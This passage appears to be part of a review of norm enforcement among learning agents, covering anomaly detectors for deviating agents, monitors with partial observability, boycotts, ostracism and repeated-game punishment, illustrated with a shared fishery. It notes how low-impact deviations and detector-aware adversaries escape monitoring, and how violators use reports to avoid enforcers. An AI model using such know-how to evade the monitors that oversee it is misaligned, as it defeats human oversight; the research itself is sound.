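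The detector takes the watched agent's actions as input, so a fisher that knows only its own catch cannot use it. The agents' policies must also be fixed, since an agent that is still learning would drift away from the predictions. A developer must first train the whole team to behave well and record thousands of episodes of good behaviour. Because the agents share a reward, none of them gains by defecting, so the detector does not solve the problem of isolated agents with conflicting interests.

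Kazari and colleagues say the detector may also fail if the watcher's observations have too little to do with the watched agent's situation, or if the task needs such exact coordination that a small departure does great harm. An adversary that knows about the detector can limit what it catches.

### Continuous actions

Many agents choose a quantity, such as the force of a motor, instead of picking an action from a list. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to such actions. They call agent j an observable neighbour of agent i if i has access to j's sequence of actions. The access can be indirect, as when a drone's successive positions reveal how it moved. Every agent needs at least one teammate with this access to its actions.

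The network now predicts a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the score for an action a is

z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

If an action with d components really follows the predicted distribution, z has mean −d/2 and variance d/2 in every situation. The earlier score lacked this property. In the fishing example a normal fisher averages −0.39, but it would average 0 if the network found all three choices equally likely. With a constant mean, the watcher can use CUSUM, a standard method for noticing that an average has shifted. It keeps a running total,

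Cₜ = max{0, Cₜ₋₁ + (−d/2 − zₜ)/√(d/2) − k},

where k is a small allowance for chance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. As in Morri and colleagues' method, the total cannot go below zero. A second total catches scores that stay too high.

The next table shows the team's average reward in four games, with the detector's AUC in brackets.

| Game | Normal play | Most harmful policy | Random actions | Slight changes to normal actions |
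|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −75.6 (0.995) | −42.7 (0.674) |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 68.1 (0.843) | 90.4 (0.653) |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.4 (0.677) | 34.7 (0.884) |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 202.1 (0.997) | 215.1 (0.581) |

The detector catches the most harmful policy almost every time. When two agents misbehaved at once, in Multiwalker and Pistonball, the AUC for detecting both was at least 0.98. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only deviations with very little effect can escape detection. That fits Pistonball, where the slight changes reduced the team's reward by about 6%, but it fits World Comm less well. Random actions there lowered the team's reward by 7.2, about two thirds of the loss from the most harmful policy, and the AUC was only 0.677.

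Good results in one setting are also weak evidence of how well other detectors work. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly detection in multi-agent systems, compares a range of methods with random guessing. Four of them (LOF, TAM, GGAD and BlindGuard) did not significantly beat it on any of four measures, although BlindGuard is specific to multi-agent systems.

### Reconstructing unseen actions

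A monitor that sees only some actions can sometimes deduce the others. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such give the example of three robots that move between six offices, a to f. A rule forbids robots to enter an occupied office. Every robot moves at every step. Robot 1 starts in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. Cameras cover only the corridors a–b, b–c and b–f.

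1. In the first step, the cameras record robot 1 moving from a to b. The other two robots move unseen.
2. In the second step, the cameras record robot 1 moving from b to c and robot 3 moving from a to b.
3. Robot 3 must therefore have been in a after the first step, so it had moved there from e. Robot 1 was in a when that step began, so robot 3 broke the rule.
4. From d, robot 2 could only have gone to a or e. Other robots occupied both when the first step began, so robot 2 broke the rule whichever way it went.

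Criado and Such call robot 3's violation "identified", because the monitor can determine which action it took, and robot 2's "discovered", because the monitor can determine only that it did something forbidden. Either kind of finding is enough to attribute a violation to a robot. A monitor using only recorded moves would have found neither violation. The finding against robot 2 assumes that it had to move, and would not hold if robots could stay where they were.

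The full version of the method lists every combination of unseen actions that fits the observations, and accepts the actions that appear in all of them. The number of combinations grows so fast that this is practical only for small groups. A version that needs less computation lists each robot's options separately. Criado and Such simulated this second version with up to 500 offices and 250 robots and measured the share of violations it found.

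| Corridors with cameras | Recorded moves only | Identified with reconstruction | Discovered as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

Reconstruction helps most when agents have few options. In the sparsest corridor networks, it raised the share of identified violations from 51% to 98%. When corridors joined every pair of offices, it raised the share only from 42% to 49%, and another 7% were discovered.

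The method raises no false alarms as long as its assumptions hold. Actions must have deterministic effects, nothing except the agents' actions may change the world, and the monitor must know what each agent can do. A fishery breaks the first two assumptions because fish breed and move on their own, and catches depend on luck. Almost any catch is possible whether or not fisher 2 cheats, so fisher 1 can rule out very little. This kind of logic uses only observations that would be impossible under compliance, for which the likelihood ratio is infinite, but almost all of fisher 1's observations have ratios close to 1.

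### Replacing a rule that nobody can monitor

If a monitor cannot check a norm, the designer can change the norm. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) describe a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about the state of the world. The monitor cannot distinguish two histories that give the same answers at every step. It is perfect for a norm if it can distinguish every history that violates the norm from every history that complies with it.

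Their example is a speed limit of 60 mph on a road where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. It cannot distinguish a car at 60 from one at 70, so it cannot enforce the limit. It can fully enforce a weaker rule that forbids only 80.

Alechina and colleagues find the best replacement in general by grouping states that the detector cannot tell apart into classes. The inner approximation of a description contains the classes in which every state fits it, and the outer approximation contains the classes in which at least one state does. To replace a prohibition, they use the inner approximation of the condition that starts it and of what it forbids, and the outer approximation of the condition that ends it. The replacement therefore starts only when the original has certainly started, forbids only what the original certainly forbids, and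 stops as soon as the original may have ended. For a duty, the replacement accepts anything that might fulfil it.

Alechina and colleagues prove that every violation of the replacement norm also violates the original, so no agent is punished for something the original allows. They also prove that, among replacements that meet this condition and that the monitor can fully check, none catches more violations of the original. Some violations still go unnoticed, and finding the replacement can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

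The method shows what a monitor can do with a quota when it sees only the total catch. Suppose two fishers may land 10 fish each, and each of their boats holds 15.

- **The rule that nobody may land more than 10.** A total above 20 proves that somebody broke it, so the best replacement is a cap of 20 on the total. It misses landings of 13 and 6, and when the total does exceed 20 the monitor may not know whom to blame.
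- **The rule that fisher 2 may not land more than 10.** The total proves a violation only if it exceeds 25, because fisher 1 might have filled its boat with 15. But if fisher 1 keeps to its quota, the total cannot exceed 25. The monitor therefore never catches fisher 2 cheating alone.

With ten fishers, the total catch would have to exceed 10 + 9 × 15 = 145, out of a possible 150, to prove that one particular fisher had broken the quota. Fisher 1 can infer more than the monitor because it can subtract its own catch from the total. This gives fisher 2's catch exactly if there are only two fishers, but with ten it gives only the sum of the other nine catches.

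A cap on the total would not work on the lake from the earlier sections, because a violation lowers the average total from 20 to 19. Luck can also produce any total when both fishers comply, so no total proves a violation, and the best replacement rule forbids nothing.

### Unusual and forbidden

Alechina and colleagues ask which violations of a given rule a monitor can prove. Learned detectors instead score how normal an agent's behaviour is, and normal behaviour may differ from permitted behaviour. The fisher that stays in port for three days gets a very low normality score but has broken no quota. It may be ill, or its boat may need repairs.

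Researchers often train detectors on normal behaviour because they cannot easily write down the rules. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) studied robots that spread out to watch an area, where each robot's right move depends on the area's shape and the other robots' positions. They trained a detector on simulations of normal robots, and it assesses each robot by the positions it broadcasts. It caught at least 80% of each type of hostile robot they tested and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of normal ones. Normal robots in this setting were designed to cooperate, so abnormal behaviour was a reasonable sign of trouble.

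Other detectors compare agents with their peers. Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, looks for faulty traffic lights by finding the ones whose behaviour stands out. The detector receives every light's observations, actions and rewards, as well as data from inside the communication system. In the main tests, with a tenth of the lights faulty, the AUC ranged from 0.843 to 0.982 depending on the fault, the size of the grid and the version of the detector. Murimi points out that reward alone is a poor guide to which light is faulty, because a low reward at one junction may come from congestion that began elsewhere. Comparison with peers works only while most of them behave properly, since if nine lights in ten broke a rule in the same way, the one that obeyed it would stand out. Murimi tested faulty shares of up to 30%.

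Norm enforcement must handle this case because selfish fishers tend to all end up breaking the quota. Suppose a network learns from fishers that overfish 95% of the time. It then scores overfishing at 0 and keeping the quota at log(0.05/0.95), or −2.94. The detector would accept every violation and flag any fisher that started to comply.

One solution is to test behaviour against a stated standard. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) tests whether play is consistent with an equilibrium. For each player and each alternative action, the test starts with a stake of 1. After every round it multiplies the stake by 1 + λg, where λ is the size of the bet and g is what the player would have gained by taking the alternative, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In equilibrium no alternative is better on average, so the stakes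 are not expected to grow. If the observer raises an alarm when any stake reaches m/α, where m is the number of combinations of player and action, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, even with a check after every round. The expected detection time grows roughly with the inverse square of the average gain, much as it does for a fisher that watches its own catch. But the observer must see everyone's actions and know how they affect each player's reward.

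In the fishery, this test flags two fishers that keep the quota and never flags two that always cheat, because its standard is equilibrium play. Two fishers that keep the quota each pass up a gain of 1 in every round, or 1/3 after rescaling. With λ = 1/3, the stake on violating grows by a factor of 10/9 a round. There are four combinations of fisher and action, so the alarm threshold for α = 5% is 80, which the stake passes after 42 rounds.

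Gauthier and colleagues also describe a version that tests play against a policy chosen in advance, which could be one that keeps the quota. That version would catch a violation that everyone commits. But many policies keep the quota, and a test against one can also flag fishers that follow another.

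## Boycotting and excluding violators

Once a detector has identified a violator, somebody still has to punish it. On the lake, the only way to do this is to overfish, which harms everybody. Suppose ten fishers share the lake and each averages 10 when everyone complies. A violation raises the violator's average by 1 and lowers the average of each of the other nine by about 0.22 (2 in total). If four of the nine respond by overfishing, the violator still averages 10.1, so it still gains from the violation. If five respond, it averages 9.9 and no longer gains. But the four fishers who go on complying then average only 8.7, and the punishment reduces each one's average by five times as much as the original violation did.

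Collective sanctions fall on the innocent as well as the guilty. Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2009), in *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement*, point out that such sanctions can also start a spiral of retaliation when the norm is to cooperate, because an agent can then punish only by breaking the norm itself. A targeted sanction lowers the violator's reward while doing as little harm as possible to everyone else. Agents can try to target a violator by competing with it for the resources it wants or by refusing to deal with it.

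### Regulation enforcement

Sun and colleagues take the competitive approach to a problem they call regulation enforcement. They assume that at least M% of agents comply, with M = 80 in their experiments. There is something to enforce if at least one agent j gains by violating:

Vⱼ(πⱼᶜ, π₋ⱼ) < Vⱼ(πⱼᴰ, π₋ⱼ) for some agent j,

where πⱼᶜ is the agent's policy if it complies, πⱼᴰ is its policy if it violates, and π₋ⱼ stands for everyone else's policies. The goal is to reverse the inequality for everyone:

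Vⱼ(πⱼᶜ, π₋ⱼ) ≥ Vⱼ(πⱼᴰ, π₋ⱼ) for every agent j.

Since nobody can rewrite a defector's policy, the compliant agents have to achieve this by changing their own.

Sun and colleagues also state the goal for a game in which each agent only chooses whether to comply or violate. Complying must be at least as good as violating whenever at least 80% of agents comply. This is a stronger requirement than making universal compliance an equilibrium, because it must also hold when a few agents violate.

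A regulation in this framework can restrict either an agent's actions or the reward function it learns from. The main example of a rule about reward functions is diminishing reward shaping, which the same four researchers proposed in 2018. It multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks as the agent's total reward over the last few steps grows, so an agent that has just gathered a lot has less reason to keep gathering. In their tests with stronger and weaker agents, this spread resources more evenly. But a strong agent has a reason not to adopt the rule, because it would collect less.

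### The detector and the boycotting reward

The detector takes an agent's sequence of actions, rewards or both, and outputs 1 for a defector and 0 for a compliant agent. To enforce a quota, it only has to count. Diminishing reward shaping is harder to check because other agents cannot see the reward an agent is learning from. For this rule, Sun and colleagues trained a small neural network on the reward sequences of agents known to be compliant or defecting. They used 10,000 sequences, half from each kind of agent, and kept a fifth for testing. Accuracy was high and improved with longer sequences.

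Each compliant agent then learns from a modified reward,

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ − B × (Σⱼ DⱼRⱼᵒᵇˢ) / (Σⱼ Dⱼ),

where Dⱼ is the detector's output for agent j and Rⱼᵒᵇˢ is the reward that others observe agent j collecting. The fraction is the average observed reward of all flagged agents. If the detector flags nobody, the fraction is undefined, and the natural reading is that there is no penalty. The number B, called the boycotting ratio, sets how much a compliant agent cares about reducing the defectors' rewards. At B = 0 it cares only about its own.

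Suppose the detector has flagged one agent. If a compliant agent takes an apple that the flagged agent would otherwise have taken, the compliant agent's modified reward rises by 1 + B. If it gives up an apple to deny the flagged agent one, its modified reward changes by B − 1, so it will do this only if B is greater than 1. When two agents are flagged, denying one of them an apple lowers their average by only half an apple, so the incentive to boycott either one is half as strong.

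### Three experiments

In the first experiment, five equally capable agents gather apples on a 20-by-20 grid. A tree disappears once agents have taken more than five apples from it, and a new tree appears elsewhere. The rule is to collect no more than three apples at a time. Four agents comply, and one collects up to five.

The second experiment uses a similar game in which one agent gathers twice as fast as the others. The rule requires every agent to use diminishing reward shaping. An agent that has collected more than two apples in the last three steps must count its next reward as −1. Only the four slower agents comply.

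Each agent learned independently for 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The table gives the average number of apples per agent over 100 further episodes.

| | Equal agents: compliant | Equal agents: defector | Stronger defector: compliant | Stronger defector: defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | 984.7 | 984.7 | 796.2 | 887.2 |
| B = 0 (no boycott) | 976.0 | 1063.3 | 795.5 | 1110.0 |
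| B = 0.5 | 963.8 | 1013.9 | 791.2 | 1045.0 |
| B = 1 | 949.5 | 891.7 | 777.8 | 969.0 |
| B = 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | 762.2 | 869.6 |
| B = 2 | 909.9 | 818.0 | 703.1 | 859.6 |

Among equal agents, violating stops being worthwhile at B = 1, where the defector gets 891.7 apples instead of the 984.7 it would get by complying. Raising B further, from 1 to 2, does more harm than good, because it reduces the defector's return by another 73.7 apples but the four compliant agents' combined return by 158.4. A stronger defector still gains by violating at B = 1, and its return doesn't fall below the 887.2 apples it would get by complying until B = 1.5.

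The third experiment uses the quota again, with ten agents and B = 2. Eight agents always comply, and Sun and colleagues varied the behaviour of the other two. Each cell gives player 1's average return, then player 2's.

| Before the boycott | Player 2 complies | Player 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 complies | 728.1, 728.1 | 677.4, 935.0 |
| Player 1 violates | 935.0, 677.4 | 844.2, 844.2 |

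| After the boycott | Player 2 complies | Player 2 violates |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 complies | 728.1, 728.1 | 683.1, 481.0 |
| Player 1 violates | 481.0, 683.1 | 677.8, 677.8 |

Before the boycott, a player earns 206.9 more by violating if the other complies and 166.8 more if the other violates, so mutual violation is the only equilibrium. After the boycott, a player loses 247.1 by violating if the other complies. If the other violates, the player gets 683.1 by complying and 677.8 by violating. Complying is better in both cases, so mutual compliance is now the only equilibrium.

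In the last comparison, when the other player violates, complying earns a player only 5.3 apples more than violating, which is less than 1% of the player's return. Sun and colleagues give no margin of error. If the true difference were slightly negative, mutual violation would also be an equilibrium, and two agents that began by violating would have no incentive to stop.

Sun and colleagues trained a separate set of agents, with fixed roles, for each cell of the matrices. The matrices therefore show that violating would earn less, but no agent had to discover this and change its behaviour.

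### Testing the premises

The case for the boycott rests on five premises:

- Agents can tell who the violators are.
- They can see how much the violators earn.
- At least 80% of agents comply from the start.
- Compliant agents will bear the cost of the boycott.
- The norm is worth enforcing.

In the two quota experiments, a simple counting rule identifies every violator without error. Sun and colleagues leave the effect of detection errors as an open question, but their results allow a rough estimate. If a defector earns 1063.3 when the detector misses it and 891.7 when the detector catches it, as in the first experiment at B = 1, the detector must catch defectors in at least 46% of episodes to make complying worthwhile. If it also flags some compliant agents, and a boycott lowers their earnings as much as it lowers a defector's, the detection rate must exceed the false alarm rate by 46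 percentage points, which is not very demanding. In the third experiment, the figure for a lone defector is also 46%. But if the other player is violating too, and the detector always catches both or neither, it must catch them in about 97% of episodes.

A false alarm could also distort the accused agent's own reward, because the sum over flagged agents in Sun and colleagues' formula includes the learner itself. If the detector wrongly flags one compliant agent and nobody else, that agent's modified reward at B = 1 is zero however many apples it collects. At B = 2, it loses modified reward for every apple it collects.

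Sun and colleagues assume that agents can see violators' earnings, which departs from the complete isolation described in their abstract. Agents also know one another's positions and where all the apples are, and a single global detector gives everyone the same verdict. Without the positions, an agent might know whom to boycott but not which apples to take, and agents that didn't share a detector might boycott different neighbours. It is reasonable to assume this knowledge in a field of apple trees, where collecting the resource is the reward and everyone can watch it happen, but less so on a road, where a driver's reward might be arriving on time. In the fishery, a fisher that sees only its own catch cannot calculate the penalty term.

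The 80% requirement matters because the boycott weakens quickly as the number of defectors grows. One defector among ten agents gets 481.0, while each of two gets 677.8. This is partly because fewer agents are boycotting more defectors, and perhaps also because the formula averages over defectors, which halves the motive to boycott each one. The advantage of complying falls from 247.1 when the other player complies to 5.3 when it violates. A third defector might well do better by violating than by complying, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. They list the smallest compliant share that would work as an open question.

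The method also requires 80% of agents to comply in the first place, which Sun and colleagues call a fairly low bar by the standards of human society. But in their third experiment, eight of the ten players comply because the experimenters built them that way. The two selfish players would violate if there were no boycott, and the other eight presumably would too if they were free to choose. The method therefore needs a large group of agents whose designers have already committed them to the rules.

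These agents must also be committed to punishing. In the first experiment, boycotting the defector at B = 1 leaves each compliant agent with 26.5 fewer apples per episode than ignoring it would. If the boycott works and the defector starts to comply, each of them gains 8.7 per episode, so it takes about three episodes of compliance to make up for one episode of boycotting. In the second experiment, the loss at B = 1.5 is 33.3 and the gain is 0.7, so it takes about 48 episodes. In the third experiment, however, when one player violates, the other gets 683.1 with the boycott and 677.4 without it, so boycotting does not seem to reduce what it gets.

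Even when boycotting benefits the group, each agent may prefer to obey the norm but leave the work of monitoring and punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding. Sun and colleagues describe the boycotting strategy as a new regulation, but the quota detector does not check whether anyone follows it. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues explain that adding a rule that agents must enforce the rules doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to enforce that rule, and so on without end. Sun and colleagues recognise that compliant agents may give up if the boycott harms them too much. They compare a high boycotting ratio to a high tax rate, which raises more money but makes more people try to evade the tax.

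The weakest premise is that these norms are worth enforcing. In the third experiment, each player gets 844.2 when both violate the norms and 728.1 when both comply. Sun and colleagues reply that overharvesting brings a short-term gain at the expense of long-term sustainability. This may be true of real orchards and fisheries, but they cannot show this with their game, because a new tree replaces every dead one and an episode ends after 1,000 steps.

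The evidence is mixed on whether violations harm the other agents within an episode. When one of the two players violates, the other loses 50.7 apples. If the eight background agents each lose the same amount, the total harvest falls by about 249 apples, so the quota protects the group. But in the first experiment, the five agents harvest more in total with a defector and no boycott (4,967 apples) than when everyone complies (4,924). In the second, the rule is supposed to protect the weaker agents, but each of them loses only 0.7 of about 796 apples when the strong agent violates it, and far more from the boycott that stops the violation.

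The modified reward works the same way for good and bad rules. If a detector flagged sellers who charged less than an agreed price, the same method could help a cartel punish them. This isn't a flaw in the boycott as an enforcement method, but it means Sun and colleagues have shown only that a boycott can make violations unprofitable under favourable conditions. To show that it also protects a shared resource, they would need a game in which overharvesting reduces what is left to harvest later.

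### Ostracism in a network

Agents that depend on one another's cooperation can ostracize a violator by refusing to deal with it. An advantage of ostracism is that innocent agents can continue to cooperate among themselves. The fishers cannot stop a violator from using the lake, but if they also help one another repair their boats, they can refuse to help repair the violator's.

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues studied ostracism in a network where agents can reach new partners only through their neighbours. An agent that wants a partner asks a neighbour for an introduction, then asks the neighbour's neighbour, and so on. The agents along the path are called mediators. Enforcers can do four things:

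- avoid a known violator by refusing to interact with it;
- block it by refusing to introduce it to anyone;
- protect others by never introducing them to it;
- inform the mediators when it breaks the norm against them.

An agent cannot make false accusations, because the mediators can check the evidence. Partners send each other encrypted messages through the mediators, and a victim can later send the mediators the plain text of a message. The mediators encrypt this text again and compare the result with the original encrypted message. Only the mediators can make this check, so the evidence doesn't spread beyond them.

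Suppose there are 100 agents, ten of them violators, and each agent has ten neighbours. If everyone only avoids agents that have already wronged them, a violator can harm each of the other 99 agents once, so there can be at most 990 violations. If everyone does all four things, a violator can break the norm at most once through each neighbour, because that neighbour then finds out and shuts it out, so there can be at most 100 violations.

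These limits hold only if all agents enforce the norm, so Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues also ran more than 550,000 simulations with populations that mixed enforcers, violators, and agents that obeyed the norm but never punished anyone. They measured the violation rate, the share of a violator's possible interactions that ended in a violation. Raising the share of enforcers from 10% to 50% lowered this rate by 17.8 percentage points. Protecting others lowered it by 7.4 points, and blocking lowered it by 3.1.

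Informing lowered the violation rate by only 0.3 points on average, and slightly increased it in long simulations. Violators also received the reports and used them to identify and avoid enforcers. Reports mostly helped enforcers find violators early on, but later they mostly helped violators find agents who would not punish them. Tree-shaped networks had the most violations for a similar reason, since an agent near the centre of a tree is on many paths and receives many reports. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest sending reports only to trusted agents.

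This method works best when a rule is easy to check and a violation, such as sending a forbidden file, harms only the violator's partner. It is poorly suited to overfishing, because the victims never agreed to interact with the violator. The agents in the simulations don't learn, and they report violations because the researchers programmed them to.

### Why a victim may stay silent

*Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that a selfish victim may prefer to keep quiet. In its main example, three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, meet in pairs at random times. At each meeting, both partners choose how much effort to make. An effort of a lowers the payoff of the person who makes it by a² and raises the partner's by a + a², so if both make an effort of a, each gains a. A person who makes no effort while the partner makes an effort of a gains a + a². Only the two partners see what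 happens at their meeting. People can hide past events from others but cannot invent them.

Suppose the players discount the future so that a gain of 1 at every later meeting with one partner is worth 1 today. If each pair relies only on its own threats, a player who shirks when the agreed effort is a gains a² today and loses future cooperation worth a, so the most effort they can sustain is 1. If everyone had to reveal everything, a player who shirked would lose both partners, and they could sustain an effort of 2. If Ann can hide her own shirking but everyone else reports honestly, they can sustain an effort of 1.25.

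But Bob has no reason to report honestly. Suppose Ann shirks on him, and he then meets Carol, who doesn't know. If he tells her, they both shut Ann out for good. Bob and Carol are then left with only each other, so they can sustain an effort of only 1, which is worth 2 to Bob (1 today and 1 in the future). If he keeps quiet, Carol makes an effort of 1.25, and Bob can shirk on her and gain 1.25 + 1.25² ≈ 2.8.

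Bob is willing to report only if the normal effort is no more than 1, which two people could sustain without help from a third. Ali and Miller prove more generally that, in their model, when honest agents shut out violators forever, nobody can expect to earn more than they would if each pair enforced cooperation on its own. The result depends partly on how the model treats time. The *Ostracism and Forgiveness Online Appendix* (2016) gives an example with discrete time steps in which permanent ostracism does better.

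The solution is to let violators return. If Bob expects to work with Ann again, he has more to lose by cheating Carol, because he would then have to wait for others to forgive him too. Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism does strictly better than permanent ostracism if people are patient enough or the group is large enough. There is also some evidence that excluded people reform. In *Gossip and ostracism promote cooperation in groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) found that excluded people later cooperated about as much as people who had never been excluded.

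The boycott that Sun and colleagues propose gives violators no comparable way to end their exclusion. They define a defector as any agent that has ever exceeded the quota, so a detector that followed this definition would keep flagging an agent after it had reformed. An agent that had broken the rule once would then have no reason to stop.

### Learning whom to deal with

Agents can also learn whom to avoid without being told to punish anyone. In research on partner selection, each agent learns both whom to choose as a partner for a prisoner's dilemma and how to play. Leung and colleagues (AAAI 2026) note that earlier successes relied on agents seeing the latest action of every possible partner. When they removed this assumption, they found, as described earlier, that partner selection failed if agents had only direct experience but succeeded with one random observer per game.

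The researchers also varied how often agents had access to everyone's latest actions. With access 30% of the time, about 85% of games ended in mutual cooperation. With access 80% of the time, cooperation matched the level earlier researchers had found with full information. Agents can therefore cooperate with far less than full information about games they did not play in, though they still need a fair amount.

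Choosing partners is a weaker sanction than ostracism in these experiments, because an agent cannot refuse to play when another agent chooses it. A defector can keep choosing cooperative partners, but many agents learned tit-for-tat, which stops it from profiting against them. Here, tit-for-tat means copying the partner's last recorded action, whether the agent had played against that partner or watched it play someone else. Two cooperators get 3 each, and a defector gets 4 against a cooperator but only 1 against another defector. Once a tit-for-tat agent had seen its partner defect, the partner could therefore get only 1 by defecting again.

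Observers also led agents to try more partners, an average of 4.26 different partners per episode compared with 1.5 without observers. With little information, agents tended to stay with familiar partners, which worked badly when a partner changed its behaviour. Larger groups needed slightly more observation. In a population of 50, mutual cooperation fell to about 85% with one observer per game and rose back above 90% with two.

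The agents remember only the last action they saw from each other agent, not the reason for it. If a tit-for-tat agent punishes a defector while a third agent watches, the third agent records only that the punisher defected, and may then punish it even though it was enforcing the norm. Cooperation survived these mistaken punishments in the experiments, but punishment is less accurately targeted than it appears.

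The experiments also contain a form of second-order free-riding, in which agents that always cooperate follow the norm but leave punishment to the tit-for-tat agents. When Leung and colleagues raised the learning rate or made agents try more random actions, more agents learned to always cooperate. This left the population less able to resist defectors, and mutual cooperation stayed below 80%.

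## Punishing on a noisy signal that everyone sees

Boycotts and ostracism only work if agents know who broke the rule and somebody is willing to accept a loss to punish them. Economists who study repeated games, in which the same players meet round after round, have found a way to enforce cooperation without either condition. If all players see the same signal and share a rule for responding to it, the threat of a general breakdown in cooperation can keep everyone compliant, even if nobody can tell who cheated. Players lose more under this arrangement when the signal is noisier.

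### When actions are visible

As shown earlier, moderately patient fishers who can read each other's logbooks can keep the quota by threatening to overfish forever after a violation, a strategy called grim trigger. Grim trigger also avoids second-order free-riding. Once fisher 2 is overfishing, fisher 1 earns 9 by overfishing and 8 by complying, so punishing is in its own interest.

The punishment can be temporary. At γ = 0.9, two rounds of mutual overfishing are enough, because a violator gains 1 today but loses 1 in each of the next two rounds, a discounted loss of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Since this threat deters both fishers, they never have to carry it out, and they lose no payoff to enforcement.

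The folk theorem generalises this result. If players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents. In the fishery, each fisher can guarantee itself 9, so the theorem covers every feasible combination that gives each fisher more than 9, up to 10 each. Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986 that the theorem always holds for two players who discount the future, but they needed an extra condition on the payoffs for larger groups.

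The folk theorem shows which outcomes are possible but doesn't predict which one players will reach. Overfishing in every round is still an equilibrium, as are many arrangements between that and full compliance. The theorem also doesn't establish whether agents that learn by trial and error would ever reach a good equilibrium.

### When the signal can be wrong

Now suppose neither fisher can see the other's catch, but both read a fish count that the harbour posts after every round. The count is bad with probability 0.1 if both complied and 0.4 if one of them violated.

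Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output. A low price may mean that a rival has secretly produced more, or only that demand was weak. In their model, the firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it falls below that level, they all compete freely for a fixed number of periods and then resume cooperating.

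In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand, and all the firms know this. They still have to respond to a low price with a price war, because if they ignored low prices whenever they believed no one had cheated, a firm could profit by cheating without setting off a price war.

After a bad count, both fishers know that the other has probably complied, and both would be better off skipping the punishment. If they can talk and agree to start afresh, each will expect to be forgiven next time too, and the threat will no longer deter violations. The scheme therefore works best among agents that cannot renegotiate or that have committed in advance to a fixed response.

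It also relies on both fishers seeing the same count. For games like the prisoner's dilemma, *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) finds that if signals are private and independent, only the one-round equilibrium meets its strict definition of equilibrium.

### What the punishment costs

Let π be each fisher's payoff when both comply and g the gain from a violation. Let p be the probability of a bad signal when both comply, and q the probability when one of them violates. The likelihood ratio of a bad signal is L = q/p. Let K be the present value of what each fisher loses when a bad signal triggers punishment.

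1. A fisher that violates gains g but raises its chance of losing K by q − p. The threat deters it if (q − p)K ≥ g, so K must be at least g/(q − p).
2. Even if both fishers comply, a bad signal arrives with probability p, so the threat costs each of them pK per round on average. With the smallest K that works, this is pg/(q − p), which equals g/(L − 1).
3. The best payoff the fishers can sustain is therefore π − g/(L − 1).

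This formula comes from *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991). It applies when punishments hurt both players alike and the players are patient enough to be deterred by them.

With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, L is 4 and K must be at least 1/0.3, or about 3.33 fish. Punishment then takes 0.33 a round from each fisher, leaving 9.67, compared with 9 without enforcement. The harshest punishment available is to overfish forever, which takes 0.67 from each fisher in every later round. The present value of that loss is 0.67γ/(1 − γ), which reaches 3.33 only if γ is at least 5/6. When the fishers could see each other's actions, γ = 1/2 was enough.

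The figure of 9.67 is a discounted average that starts from a period of compliance, so it understates how often the fishers end up punishing each other. At γ = 0.9, a bad count must trigger eight rounds of overfishing. Periods of compliance last ten rounds on average, so the fishers overfish in about 44% of all rounds even though neither ever cheats. Extremely patient fishers need only about five rounds of punishment, which still take up a third of all rounds.

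If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, L is only 4/3. K must then be 10 fish, the average loss from punishment rises to 3 fish a round, and the formula gives a payoff of 7, which is worse than the 9 that each fisher gets with no enforcement. The scheme couldn't work in any case, because going back to unrestrained fishing would leave the fishers better off. In this fishery, a bad signal must be more than twice as likely after a violation as after compliance for joint punishment to be better than no enforcement.

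### Why later reports can be better

The fishers incur the expected loss in the formula once per report, so they lose less if they receive fewer reports. Suppose that the harbour posts the counts for two rounds together, and the fishers punish only if both counts are bad. When both fishers comply, the probability of punishment is 0.01. A single violation raises it to 0.04, so K must be 1/0.03, or about 33 fish. The expected loss is 0.01 × 33 = 0.33, the same as before, but it is now spread over two rounds. Each fisher's average rises to about 9.83.

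The fishers need more patience for this. The threatened loss is ten times as large, and γ must be at least about 0.98. The harbour must also keep the first count secret until the second round is over. If the fishers saw a good first count, they would know that no punishment could follow, and both would overfish in the second round.

This is an example of a more general finding by Pearce and colleagues, who compared the effects of a lower interest rate (which makes partners more patient), more frequent decisions and quicker reports on a partnership. The three changes have the same effect when partners can see each other's actions, but different effects when the signals are noisy. In that case, quicker reports can make cooperation harder for patient partners.

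### When the signal shows whose fault it was

Joint punishment lowers the two fishers' combined payoff. If fisher 2 instead paid fisher 1 a fine after a bad count, their combined payoff would not change. But when both fishers share a single count, a bad result is equally strong evidence against each of them. The fine would also give fisher 1 a reason to cheat, because its own violations would produce bad counts too.

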